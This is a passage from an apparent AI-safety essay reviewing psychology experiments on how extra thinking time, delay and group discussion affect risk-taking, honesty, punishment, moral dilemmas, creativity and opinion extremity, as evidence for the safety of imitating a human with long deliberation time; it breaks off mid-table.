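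Other researchers found the opposite pattern. Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, gave 40 students gambles with stated odds and based each student's deadline on their practice times. Hurried students gambled on losses 32% of the time, compared with 38% when they had longer (d = 0.34, a small to moderate effect). They gambled slightly more on gains when hurried, 40% compared with 34%, but that difference could easily be chance. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus Fugit*, likewise found that haste made people more cautious about losses but had no effect on their choices about gains.

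Saqib and Chan, in *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences*, propose that such a reversal happens because hurried people focus on the largest possible outcome and compare everything with it. A sure $5 feels like a disappointment next to a possible $10 win, so they gamble. When they could instead lose $10, a sure loss of $5 feels like a relief, so they accept it.

Kirchler and colleagues think their disagreement with *Tempus Fugit* may come from its smaller samples, more complicated gambles and four-second limit, all of which could add random error. That's plausible, but it doesn't show which pattern is typical. Wegier and Spaniol's gambles also had odds between 10% and 90%, so the effect of time may depend on the odds as well as on whether money is won or lost.

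Even the overall direction of the effect changes from task to task. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, had 38 students bet either 10 or 50 jiao at even odds. The students chose the larger bet most often when they had only one second. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025) describes a game in which people pump up a balloon for rewards and lose them if it bursts. A three-second limit made people more cautious. They averaged 5.7 pumps, compared with 7.9 for those who could take their time.

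In the balloon study, people with unlimited time behaved quite differently depending on what they thought about. When the researchers prompted them to think about the regret they might feel, they pumped only 5.6 times, about as cautiously as the hurried players.

A large meta-analysis confirms that the results are mixed. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) gathered 213 effects from four decades of research, covering 65,574 people. Haste increased risk-taking in 38.5% of the effects and reduced it in 61.5%. These percentages don't measure how large the effects were, but they do rule out a simple rule that haste makes people reckless.

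The meta-analysis also goes against Kirchler and colleagues on losses. Belli and colleagues found that haste tended to make people less willing to take risks when researchers framed outcomes as losses than when they framed them as gains. Culture may explain some of the conflict, because they also found that hurried people follow prospect theory in countries such as India and do the reverse in countries such as the United States. But culture can't explain all of it, because haste made Kirchler's American volunteers gamble less on gains and more on losses, which is the opposite of the American pattern in the meta-analysis.

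### Learning the odds instead of reading them

In real life, people rarely see the odds written down. In Wegier and Spaniol's second experiment, 49 students learned the odds by sampling each gamble as often as they liked before choosing. Hurried students sampled about 9 times and the others about 13, but haste had no overall effect on how often they gambled. With so few students, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

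The extra samples make people more likely to see rare outcomes. Someone who samples 9 times has a 39% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten, and 13 samples reduce this to 25%. Either number of samples would almost certainly miss an outcome that occurs one time in a million. A slowed-down human who could experiment would learn a great deal about common risks long before learning anything about the rarest ones, and experimenting is not a safe way to learn about catastrophes.

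### People who miss the deadline

Someone who runs out of time gives no answer, so the answers researchers collect may come from an unusual group. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues measured this problem in *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* (2018). They had 379 students in Munich choose between gambles both with and without a tight deadline, and 90 ran out of time at least once.

When they had plenty of time, those 90 students chose more carefully than the others. They spent 324 seconds on 24 choices, compared with 221 for the others, chose gambles with better average payoffs, and were less easily tempted by a conspicuous possible win. A researcher who left such people out of only the hurried group could mistake a difference between people for an effect of haste.

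Kocher and colleagues list 15 earlier studies and suspect this problem in six, including Kirchler's. Most of the others put people under too little pressure for a weak result to be informative. Only one study on the list, by Busemeyer in 1985, has neither problem, and according to them it found the same pattern as Kirchler.

The bias is probably small in Kirchler's experiments. Hurried people missed only about 3% to 6% of the gain and loss questions. Even if they had refused to gamble on every loss question they missed, they would still have gambled more on losses than the waiting group in all four experiments.

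### From twenty seconds to a thousand years

A 20-second wait would have to double about thirty times to reach a thousand years. Kirchler's two waits, of 7 and 20 seconds, are less than two doublings apart, and the longer one did not have a larger effect. Waiting reduced gambling on losses by 8.6 and 8.8 points in the experiments with the 7-second wait, and by 8.0 and 5.8 points in those with the 20-second wait. The countries and stakes also differed, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people benefit from a moment to reread the question and gain little from more time after that.

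That may be because a coin flip for €10 leaves little to think about. Gong's students took two to two and a half seconds with no time limit, and Kocher's used about four of the 14 minutes they had for 24 choices. A group with no deadline shows how long people bother to think about a small bet, but not what they would decide if they kept thinking. On a harder question, the effect of time might keep growing long after it levelled off here, or it might reverse when the person came across a new argument.

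The experimenters also supplied the options. In the model of searching and checking, much of the danger comes from plans that nobody in a hurry would think of. A person choosing between €4 and a coin flip can't look for a third plan, however long they wait, so these experiments test only how people judge options, not how they search for them. Even the judging is unusually easy, because the worst possible loss is on the screen, whereas someone with a dangerous plan may have to discover the harm for themselves.

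The stakes were also small. Average payments in Kirchler's experiments ranged from $5.53 in the United States to about $19 in Sweden. Any loss came out of a fee that people had received for taking part, so nobody could leave with less money than they came with. None of the choices had irreversible consequences.

This makes even the encouraging result hard to extend. Suppose that longer waits kept moving people towards judging every gamble by its average outcome. That is sensible for a $10 bet, but someone who judged gambles with a whole city that way would accept a coin flip between destroying it and making it slightly more than twice as prosperous. Most people who ignore risk over $10 surely wouldn't ignore it over a city, but if they grow more neutral about risk in small bets, that doesn't mean they have become safer.

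Kirchler's figures allow a rough check on whether waiting makes people differ more in their risk-taking, as it would if a few of them developed extreme attitudes. The spread in how often individuals gambled was almost the same in both groups, with a standard deviation of about 32 points on gains and 33 on losses. But each person answered only four or five questions of each kind, and the most extreme response was to gamble every time, so the measure can't distinguish someone who enjoys a small bet from someone who would bet everything they own.

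## Experiments on time and harm to other people

Losing a bet in a laboratory harms nobody but the bettor, so researchers study harm to others with games in which one player can share money with another, lie to them or fine them, and with imaginary dilemmas in which somebody has to die. Most of the delays again last seconds or minutes, though a few last a day.

### Sharing with a group

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people are more generous when they don't stop to think. In their public goods game, four strangers each decided how much of their money to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among them. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they give. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), people who decided within 10 seconds gave 67% of their money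 on average, while those who took longer gave 53%.

Bouwmeester and colleagues later organised 21 repeats of one of these experiments and fixed the analysis in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined the results and found that hurried people gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, which is practically no difference. The same calculation on the original data shows hurried people giving 8.6 points more.

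The original analysis excluded everyone who broke the time rule. When the replicators did the same, hurried people again seemed more generous, by 10.4 points. But 65.9% of the hurried group had missed the deadline, so this analysis compared a fast minority with nearly everyone in the other group. On these figures, hurried people who missed the deadline gave roughly 16 points less than those who met it. Excluding them makes time pressure appear to increase generosity even if it has no effect. Kocher and colleagues warned of the same problem in gambling experiments, where far fewer people ran out of time.

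Counting everyone also has a weakness. If two-thirds of the hurried group took longer than 10 seconds, the experiment mostly tests the effect of being told to hurry. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of this research, describes how Everett and colleagues largely solved this problem. They let people practise first and allowed 15 seconds, which cut missed deadlines to 2%, and hurried people did cooperate more. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports the same result from a group with no connection to Rand's, but notes that none of 12 earlier time experiments by unconnected groups had found this effect.

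Meta-analyses disagree about whether intuition makes people more cooperative. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 people and concluded that it does. Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments in 2019 and found that the effect came entirely from those that told people to rely on their emotions, an instruction that may reveal what the experimenter hopes to see. Rand replied that they had left out relevant games and two field experiments on returning a lost glove. When he included these, the effect remained even without the studies that mentioned emotion. A short delay may therefore make people slightly less generous, but the effect is fragile if it depends on which games count as cooperation.

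Ten seconds may also be too long to capture a first impulse. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Capraro and Cococcioni started the clock while people were still reading the instructions, and the hurried group cooperated less. Capraro acknowledges that some people in that group may not have understood the game.

Another experiment in Capraro's review is more relevant to an imitated human with more time to think, because it looked at differences between people. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani charged one group 30 cents for every second they took and paid the other group €1 for waiting more than 10 seconds. Haste had no overall effect on giving, but it made generous people more generous and competitive people more competitive. Similarly, when Chen and Krajbich had people make 200 choices about dividing money, haste made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish.

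Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that people with more time adjust their first response towards what they think is the norm. If longer thought had the same effect, extreme people would move towards everyone else, and the one person in a thousand who is dangerous would become rarer. But a norm only restrains someone who still cares what others think, and a person who has been alone with their thoughts for centuries may not.

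### Lying, with and without a victim

Experiments on honesty mostly use two kinds of task. In one, people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, so a liar takes money from the experimenter's budget. In the other, one player knows which of two options would pay a second player more and can profit by lying about it, which gives the lie an identifiable victim.

In 2019, Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues combined 73 studies with 12,711 people in total. Capraro reports that they found making people rely on intuition led more of them to lie when the lie hurt nobody in particular, but made no difference when there was an identifiable victim. Köbis and colleagues think that people have an intuitive rule against hurting others, which cancels out the selfish impulse once they can picture a victim.

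On this evidence, extra thought helps most when people cannot see their victims. That is somewhat encouraging, because most victims of a very large plan would be people the planner had never met. But inflating a dice score at a university's expense is very different from harming a population, and studies disagree even about the dice games. Shalvi and colleagues found that a 20-second limit increased cheating, but two preregistered replications did not. Andersen and colleagues gave people a day to think before a similar game, and it had no effect on cheating. A day also had no effect on how much people gave away in a separate game.

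Most of these experiments are also limited because people know how to cheat before the clock starts. Capraro and his colleagues started the clock before telling players what a lie would earn them, and found that players with 5 seconds to answer were more honest than those who had to wait 30. Lohse, Simon and Konrad also found that time pressure made people more honest when nobody had told them in advance that they could lie. They traced this to hurried people failing to notice the opportunity.

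This is a small example of the search effect, which the gambling experiments could not test. People with more time found a harmful option that others had missed. The extra time also gave them a chance to reject it, but some of them chose the harmful option.

Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Intuition or Deliberation?*, tested whether the effect of time depends on both the person and the victim. They chose 80 adolescents from about 500 in China who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Half came from the most honest 15% and had reported their dice rolls truthfully, while the other half came from the least honest 15% and had cheated. The adolescents looked at pairs of pictures and earned up to 2 yuan a pair by saying they had spotted three differences, although some pairs had only one or two.

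Everyone answered twice, first within 1.2 seconds while trying to remember a pattern of dots, and then after looking at the pictures again and thinking for at least 3 seconds. In one round, any reward they didn't claim went to another person, while in the other, nobody else lost anything.

| | Nobody else loses | Another person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Less honest adolescents | Lied less after thinking | Lied more after thinking |
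| More honest adolescents | Lied more after thinking | No significant difference |

When nobody else lost anything, thinking brought the two groups closer together, much as it did in the sharing games. When there was a victim, thinking made the less honest group even less honest (partial η² = 0.33, where 0.14 is conventionally large). By contrast, a meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues found no effect of intuition when there was an identifiable victim. Yin and Zhang suspect that the meta-analysis was skewed because it included unequal numbers of studies with and without such victims.

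The adolescents' results also need caution because the considered answer always came second, after another look at the same pictures, and therefore reflects more than extra thought. Yin and Zhang also chose people from the two extremes of honesty, who may not behave like everyone else. Even so, their results make it hard to believe that extra time has a single effect on honesty.

### Punishing other people

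Lying for money is selfish, but people also harm others because they think it is right. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both gain 10 cents if both cooperate, and neither gains if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 20 cents and the cooperator loses 10. Afterwards, a player could pay a few cents to make their partner lose ten times as much. Each person played 20 rounds against 20 partners, which were really computer programs.

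The researchers classed punishment as "moral" when a cooperator punished a defector, "hypocritical" when a defector punished another defector, and "antisocial" when a defector punished a cooperator. They also estimated how often people punished regardless of what had happened. They warned against reading too much into the labels, since a cooperator may punish out of revenge.

In the first experiment, 206 people had either unlimited time or 5 seconds for each decision. The time limit reduced moral punishment (w = 0.06) but increased antisocial punishment (w = 0.05) and punishment without regard to what the partner had done (w = 0.09). In the second, 508 people either decided immediately whether to punish or spent 30 seconds thinking first. The pause increased both moral punishment (w = 0.04) and hypocritical punishment (w = 0.03) and left the other kinds unchanged. All these effects are below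 0.1, the usual threshold for a small effect.

So people in a hurry did more harm at random, while people who paused did more harm for a reason. Most of us would prefer harm done for a reason, and punishing defectors can help a group to cooperate. But a quantilizer's bound depends on how much harm an action does, not on the motive. The rise in hypocritical punishment is also a little worrying, because a pause made people who had just defected more willing to fine someone else for defecting.

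Philippsen and colleagues then gave 527 people the same 30 seconds but told them what to think about. People who considered their own profit cooperated less (w = 0.06), used less moral punishment (w = 0.03) and used more antisocial punishment (w = 0.04) than people who considered whether their partner had been fair. Both groups had equal time, so the difference came from what they thought about. A designer who imagines a person with a thousand years to think can choose the length of time, but would find it much harder to control what the person thinks about.

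Delay seems to reduce punishment in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a low offer means giving up money to punish the proposer. Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that people who waited 10 minutes before answering were more likely to accept low offers than people who could answer at once. Capraro lists similar results for delays of 5 and 15 minutes.

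One possible explanation is that anger takes several minutes to fade, so 30 seconds gives people time to plan a punishment but not to calm down. The cost of punishing may also matter. Someone who rejects an offer of 20 cents out of a dollar gives up 20 cents to take 80 from the other player. In the experiments by Philippsen and colleagues, taking 80 cents would have cost only 8. People who consider this cost could therefore reject fewer offers and still impose more fines.

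Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Wang and colleagues found that even bystanders, who had lost nothing, punished less after waiting 150 seconds than when they had to decide within 30. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz had participants wait 24 hours before responding to unfair offers. After the wait, participants rejected fewer offers of lottery tickets, but no fewer offers of cash. If anger alone explained the rejections, a day's wait should have reduced both.

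### Killing one person to save five

The fines in these games came to 50 cents at most, whereas sacrificial dilemmas involve killing. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to switch it onto another track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of switching the trolley but not of pushing the man.

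These dilemmas matter most for the slowed-down human because people can choose to do harm after careful thought. When someone lies for money or punishes in anger, more thought may show them that it is wrong. Someone who has carefully weighed one death against five and decided to push the man already knows about the harm and thinks it is worthwhile. In the model of searching and checking, this is an undetectable flaw. The same reasoning could justify killing a million people to save a billion.

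Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgement predicts that extra thought makes people more willing to push the man, because a fast, emotional response tells them not to, while slower reasoning tends to favour saving more lives. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a later version of the review with a meta-analysis, gives the idea some support. Capraro concludes that intuition makes people avoid harming others, especially when they might be harmed themselves. If so, extra thought could weaken a useful restraint on harming others.

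Some early experiments fit Greene's theory. Suter and Hertwig gave 67 students either a deadline or a delay, and found that hurried students were less willing to approve of the sacrifice in the hardest dilemmas. In a second study, they told 80 students either to deliberate or to answer intuitively. Greene and his colleagues had 82 students watch for a particular digit while they judged dilemmas. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) recounts that the distraction slowed judgments in favour of the sacrifice. That may reveal something about how people reach such judgments, but a quantilizer's base distribution depends on what people decide rather than how long they take.

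Larger and later experiments are less favourable to the theory. Tinghög and colleagues report one with 1,102 people in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). Hurried people approved of the sacrifice in 48.6% of dilemmas, and people who had to wait approved in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

In one experiment, Bago and De Neys asked 101 people twice whether they approved of sacrificing one person to save five. People answered first under a deadline while memorising a pattern of dots, and then again after careful thought. Most of those who approved the second time had also approved the first time. Comparing one death with five may be simple enough to do without slow reasoning.

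Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 people. Some studies varied how much time people had, while others distracted people, tired them out or told them how to think. More thought made people slightly more willing to approve of the sacrifice, but the effect was 0.06 standard deviations and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If half of people approved initially, an effect of that size would raise approval by two or three percentage points, and an effect of 0.12, the top of the confidence interval, would raise it by about five.

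Even that estimate may be too high, because Rehren found signs that small studies contradicting Greene's theory had tended to go unpublished. One correction for this gave an estimate of −0.02 and another gave −0.11, though the second is known to overcorrect. Restricting the analysis to dilemmas like the footbridge, where the theory should work best, gave an effect of only 0.03.

An average near zero could hide effects in opposite directions. Rehren attributes about 81% of the variation to differences between results within the same study, which suggests that details such as the choice of dilemma matter a lot. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) cites experiments in which time pressure made people more willing to sacrifice someone, made them less willing, or had no effect. In some, the effect depended on whether one death would save five people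 or 500. The paper's own finding is that thinking about the reasons for their choices makes people pay more attention to moral rules. A person who thinks for longer may find better arguments either for or against killing the one.

### Fairness, efficiency and repugnance

Rules and results conflict more mildly when an unequal division of money would leave people better off overall. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 1,501 people. Each person made six choices. In each, they could either give themselves and a stranger 10 units of money each or choose an unequal division. Half had to decide within 7 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. The table gives the share who chose the unequal division.

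| Alternative | Hurried | After a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for me, 6 for the stranger | 12% | 11% |
| 16 for me, 4 for the stranger | 36% | 35% |
| 12 for me, 4 for the stranger | 30% | 23% |
| 10 for me, 18 for the stranger | 36% | 44% |
| 11 for me, 19 for the stranger | 38% | 48% |
| 8 for me, 16 for the stranger | 8% | 14% |

People who waited cared more about the total. They were more willing to let the stranger get much more than they got, and less willing to take 2 extra when that left the stranger with 6 less. The share of people who consistently favoured the larger total was 8 or 12 percentage points higher after a wait, depending on the classification method. When the total stayed the same, as in the choice of 16 and 4, waiting made no difference.

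Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma. Haste made people cooperate more when the benefit of cooperating was less than twice the cost, but less when the benefit was generally more than four times the cost. So a short pause seems to make people pay more attention to how much good an action does. In these games that mostly helped the other person, but concern for the total good also leads people to sacrifice one person for five.

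Persson and Tinghög tested whether the same concern applied to things many people find morally repugnant. They asked about four imaginary cases, such as a legal kidney market that would save patients but whose sellers would mostly be poor. People accepted the efficient but repugnant option about 33% of the time when hurried and about 31% when made to wait, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated four statements about trading moral values for practical gains. Their average rating hardly differed between the groups, and for a statement about a utilitarian sacrifice involving a vaccine, the averages were 4.05 and 4.04 on a seven-point scale.

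The experiment can't quite establish the reassuring conclusion that people who grew more concerned with totals still refused to cross moral lines, because participants made real choices about money but only hypothetical ones about kidneys.

### Whether these answers predict behaviour

These experiments use hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge, and a common objection is that people's answers predict their conduct poorly. Rehren's meta-analysis is even less direct evidence about conduct, since it covers only judgments about what is right and excludes studies that asked people what they would do.

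Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested the objection in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. Participants did not know the shock was fake. Their answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions about the slowed-down human from trolley experiments, but it doesn't make that human any safer. People who only imagined the mice were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse as people who believed the shock was real, so the hypothetical answers understated people's willingness to do harm for a greater good. But shocking a mouse is much less serious than killing a person, and the experiment did not test whether extra time would have changed what people did.

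If answers about trolleys are weak evidence of conduct, then Rehren's reassuring near-zero effect is also weak evidence about whether long thought would make people more willing to act. The games with real money are better evidence of behaviour, and in them the effect of a pause depended on the kind of harm. Pausing increased fines on defectors but made people less likely to take a little for themselves at a stranger's expense.

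Rehren's result offers little comfort for another reason. In Tinghög's experiment, people approved of the sacrifice almost half the time, whether or not they had to hurry. Yet hardly anyone in real life kills one stranger to save five. This must be largely because people are almost never sure it would work, whereas in a dilemma the experimenter tells them it will.

Someone planning a real catastrophe for the greater good would first have to convince themselves that the disaster they hoped to prevent was coming, that their plan would prevent it and that nothing less harmful would. Years of thinking would give them time to build that case, which a person in a hurry has little chance to do, but also time to find the mistakes in it. Even if extra time never changed anyone's answer to a trolley problem, it could still make catastrophic actions more common by persuading more people that they were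 facing one in real life.

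## Experiments on unusual ideas and extreme opinions

The gambling and trolley experiments gave people a fixed set of options. Psychologists who study creativity let people come up with their own, and have long asked whether people's later ideas are stranger than their earlier ones. Others have studied whether people's opinions become more extreme when they dwell on them, alone or in a group.

### Later ideas in a session

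In the usual test, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object. In 1957 Christensen, Guilford and Wilson gave adults this and similar tasks for 12 to 16 minutes each, and had them draw a line under their latest answer every two minutes. The answers became more creative as time passed. Many researchers have since found the same pattern, which they call the serial order effect.

Beaty and Silvia (2012), in *Why do ideas get more creative across time?*, measured the effect more precisely. They gave 133 students 10 minutes to type creative uses for a brick, while software recorded the time of each answer. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it or when. The scores rose sharply, then began to level off. Students gave 13.6 answers on average and produced them much faster in the first two minutes than afterward.

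The traditional explanation is that each thought sets off related ones, so people need time to get from garden walls to anything remote. Beaty and Silvia think people also have to give up a poor way of searching. They cite experiments by Gilhooly and colleagues, who asked people to think aloud during the task. About 97% started by remembering uses they already knew, and most eventually switched to a more productive method, such as imagining the object taken apart.

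The students who scored highest on six tests of reasoning had last ideas that were hardly any better than their first. They don't seem to have been silently discarding obvious answers, since they took no longer than the other students to type their first one. A designer would presumably imitate someone capable, so a few extra minutes might not make that person's ideas much stranger. But thinking of uses for a brick is easy, and even a brilliant person's first idea for curing a disease is unlikely to be their best.

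### A small effect on average

The serial order effect is easy to find but not very large. *“Robust” but Tiny* (Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly, 2026) analysed 4,752 ideas from 202 people in Germany, who had two and a half minutes per object to come up with ideas for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope. The effect was 0.31 standard deviations when people rated the ideas, 0.38 when the score depended on how few others had given the same answer, and only 0.06 when it depended on a computed distance in meaning.

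An idea's place in the list explained little of the variation in originality, at most 3.5%. Barbot and colleagues put the figure for the brick experiment at about 5%.

A small increase in average originality can still make very unusual ideas much more common. Suppose originality follows a bell curve, and later ideas are 0.31 standard deviations more original on average. A level of originality reached by only one in a million early ideas would then be about 4.4 times as common among later ones. Real ratings are lopsided, so this is only a rough illustration.

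These results complicate the model of searching and checking, in which every plan had the same chance of being catastrophic. If later plans are more unusual, and unusual plans are more often dangerous, that chance rises as the search goes on. But new ideas also come more slowly, so ten times as much thinking produces fewer than ten times as many plans. The rise in originality may also not last, since human ratings in the German data flattened and then started to fall towards the end of the longest lists.

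Picking a person whose ideas stay ordinary would also be hard. Barbot and colleagues found that someone whose ideas became much more original for one object did not reliably show the same pattern for another. How people use their time may matter more than how long they have. Barbot and colleagues cite work by Gonthier and Besançon in which people who listed fewer ideas had more original ones throughout, perhaps because they put more effort into each.

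### Stopping too early

Lucas and Nordgren (2020), in *The creative cliff illusion*, report eight studies in which people expected their creativity to decline during a session, but on average it held steady or improved. According to a summary from Nordgren's business school, quoted on the research blog beSpacific, people who believe more strongly in the decline produce fewer creative ideas. People who do a lot of creative work are less likely to expect a decline that doesn't happen.

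People may often stop before they run out of good ideas, so their records contain few of the ideas they would have reached by continuing. A slowed-down human has to continue, which helps if the aim is to find a new drug but makes ordinary behaviour a poor guide to the plans that human will produce.

### Thinking of a plan and choosing it

Participants in the brick experiment listed uses for a brick but didn't have to act on any of them. Someone listing uses may well think of throwing one through a window, and hardly anyone who thinks of this does it. The instructions also asked for clever and original answers, whereas a person with a real problem mostly wants something that works. The raters scored novelty, remoteness and cleverness, so we can't tell from their scores whether later ideas were also more harmful.

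Choosing which ideas to share can even reverse the usual order. Barbot and colleagues describe an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which people thought of ideas alone and then shared them with a group. The quality of the shared ideas peaked early and then fell, apparently because people shared their best ideas first to make a good impression. They had already thought of all the ideas, so what they shared depended on which ones they judged worth sharing.

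The creativity experiments therefore support one half of the model, the claim that a longer search brings up stranger plans, but they don't show that people adopt those plans. Whether people adopt them depends on what they come to believe and want, and thinking can change both.

### Dwelling on an opinion alone

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that just thinking about something can make people's attitudes toward it more extreme, even with no new information and nobody to argue with, which is called the mere thought effect. Sadler and Tesser (1973) introduced people to a likeable or dislikeable partner, then let some think about the partner and distracted the rest. The people who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and the dislikeable one less, than the distracted people did.

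Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, tried the same thing with imaginary people. They had 64 students read personality descriptions of four or eight adjectives and rate each person from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). They then picked descriptions that a student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. The student spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire, and then rated the person again.

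After thinking, 52% of the ratings became more extreme, compared with 39% after the distraction. Thought made a clear difference when students had read four adjectives, but virtually none when they had read eight. Tesser and Cowan suggest that people fill in missing details to match their first impression, and that a fuller description leaves fewer to fill in. However, the students' lists of their thoughts didn't show the expected pattern, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

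If this is right, a person alone in a sealed room is in a bad position, because their knowledge of any new plan is incomplete and they have unlimited time to fill the gaps with details that suit their first impression. Access to facts might help, although facts chosen to support a view would presumably have the opposite effect.

Ratings moved only about half a point on average for students who thought about a four-adjective description. But if thinking pushes everyone further in the direction they already lean, it can make most people more cautious while making dangerous people more common. Suppose ratings of some drastic plan follow a bell curve on the same scale, with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and only people at +3 or above would carry it out, which is about one person in 32,000. If thinking moves every rating 15% further from zero, roughly what Tesser and Cowan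 saw with four adjectives, the average person becomes more opposed, but about one person in 11,000 would now carry out the plan.

### When thought stops working

Tesser and Conlee (1975) found that the longer people thought, the more likely their attitudes were to become extreme. But Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, found that the effect reversed when people had too much time. Those people struggled to think of more thoughts, which seems to have made them less confident in the ones they had.

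This is one of the few findings in which more time works against extreme opinions, and it came from people thinking alone. It may not apply to an imitated human given more time to think, because a student runs out of thoughts about an imaginary stranger quite quickly, while someone could keep having new thoughts about a political theory or a plan to reorganise the world for years.

In three experiments, people who worry about being wrong spent more of their thinking time on points against their first view than other people did. Their attitudes then softened or hardened depending on how confident they were in those thoughts. A person who keeps looking for objections may therefore end up either more moderate or certain of having answered them all.

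Lord and Rebollar (2022) had people describe the personalities of supporters and opponents of legal abortion, while a comparison group listed synonyms for traits. Those who described the two sides reported warmer attitudes towards people who agreed with them and colder attitudes towards people who didn't. The experiment varied how people spent their time rather than how much time they had, so it repeats only part of Tesser's finding.

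Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain how a policy works made them more moderate, because they noticed how little they understood. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three preregistered attempts to repeat this, with 306, 405 and 343 people, none of which found the key effects. This is disappointing, because careful explanation sounds like what a designer would want from an imitated human with more time to think.

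The most extreme people are also hard to measure. *Confronting Core Issues* (2024) points out that someone already at the end of a rating scale can't give a more extreme rating. Tesser and Cowan avoided this problem by starting with moderate ratings, but they therefore learned nothing about the people who would matter most to a quantilizer.

### Groups that lean one way

In 1961, James Stoner found that groups made riskier decisions than people did alone, an effect that became known as the risky shift. According to Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, people read about situations with a safer and a riskier option, chose for themselves, and then discussed the same situations until the group agreed. The experiment is close to a test of whether companions would keep an imitated person sensible, as a designer might hope, and its result goes against the common-sense expectation that a group would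 restrain its rasher members.

Stoner's participants were all male graduate students of industrial management, who may not have wanted to look timid in front of one another. But Wallach, Kogan and Bem got a similar result in 1962 with people for whom risk-taking mattered less. Members' private choices also became riskier, so they weren't just going along with the group. The change was still there two to six weeks later. In a related experiment with real money, groups were more likely than individuals to attempt harder problems with higher payoffs.

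Later researchers found questions on which discussion made groups more cautious. *Group Polarization*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, treats the risky and cautious shifts as two forms of one process, whose direction depends on members' initial views. For example, *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) says that people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it even more after talking to each other.

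There are two main explanations for why group discussion makes opinions more extreme. One is that when most members lean one way, most of their arguments support that side, so everyone hears new reasons for what they already thought. The other is that members discover that others agree with them, and may move further to keep up. One experiment separated the two by letting some people see each other's answers without discussing them, and letting others discuss without first exchanging answers. Opinions shifted in both cases, but the overall results better supported the explanation based on arguments.

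For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even anonymous opinions became more extreme, and that opinions within each side became significantly less varied.

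That combination is awkward for a quantilizer. The base distribution narrows, as it does when one person settles on a favourite plan, but its centre also moves away from where the group started. Imitating a panel of copies of one trusted person would be a particularly risky way to give that person others to think with, because the copies would all start with the same leanings. They might strengthen one another's worst convictions even if they caught one another's arithmetic errors.

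Juries show the same tendency when they decide how severely to punish someone. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, by Hastie and Sunstein, reports that juries' awards of punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, tend to be far higher than the median juror wanted before discussion. In the earlier experiments on fines, a pause to think made people punish defectors slightly more, but a group that starts out angry may increase the punishment much more.

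### A weekend with the other side

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed deliberative polls to avoid these problems. A deliberative poll brings together a random sample of the public, gives them arguments for and against each proposal, and has them discuss the proposals in mixed groups. Moderators try to give both sides a hearing and keep their own views to themselves. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another. They don't vote or try to reach agreement, and they give their final opinions in confidential questionnaires, which should reduce the pressure to conform.

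*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, the largest test of the method covered here. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, in groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

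Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized between Democrats and Republicans. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of them, and the researchers count 19 of these shifts as significant. The control group barely changed. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
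|---|---|---|---|---|
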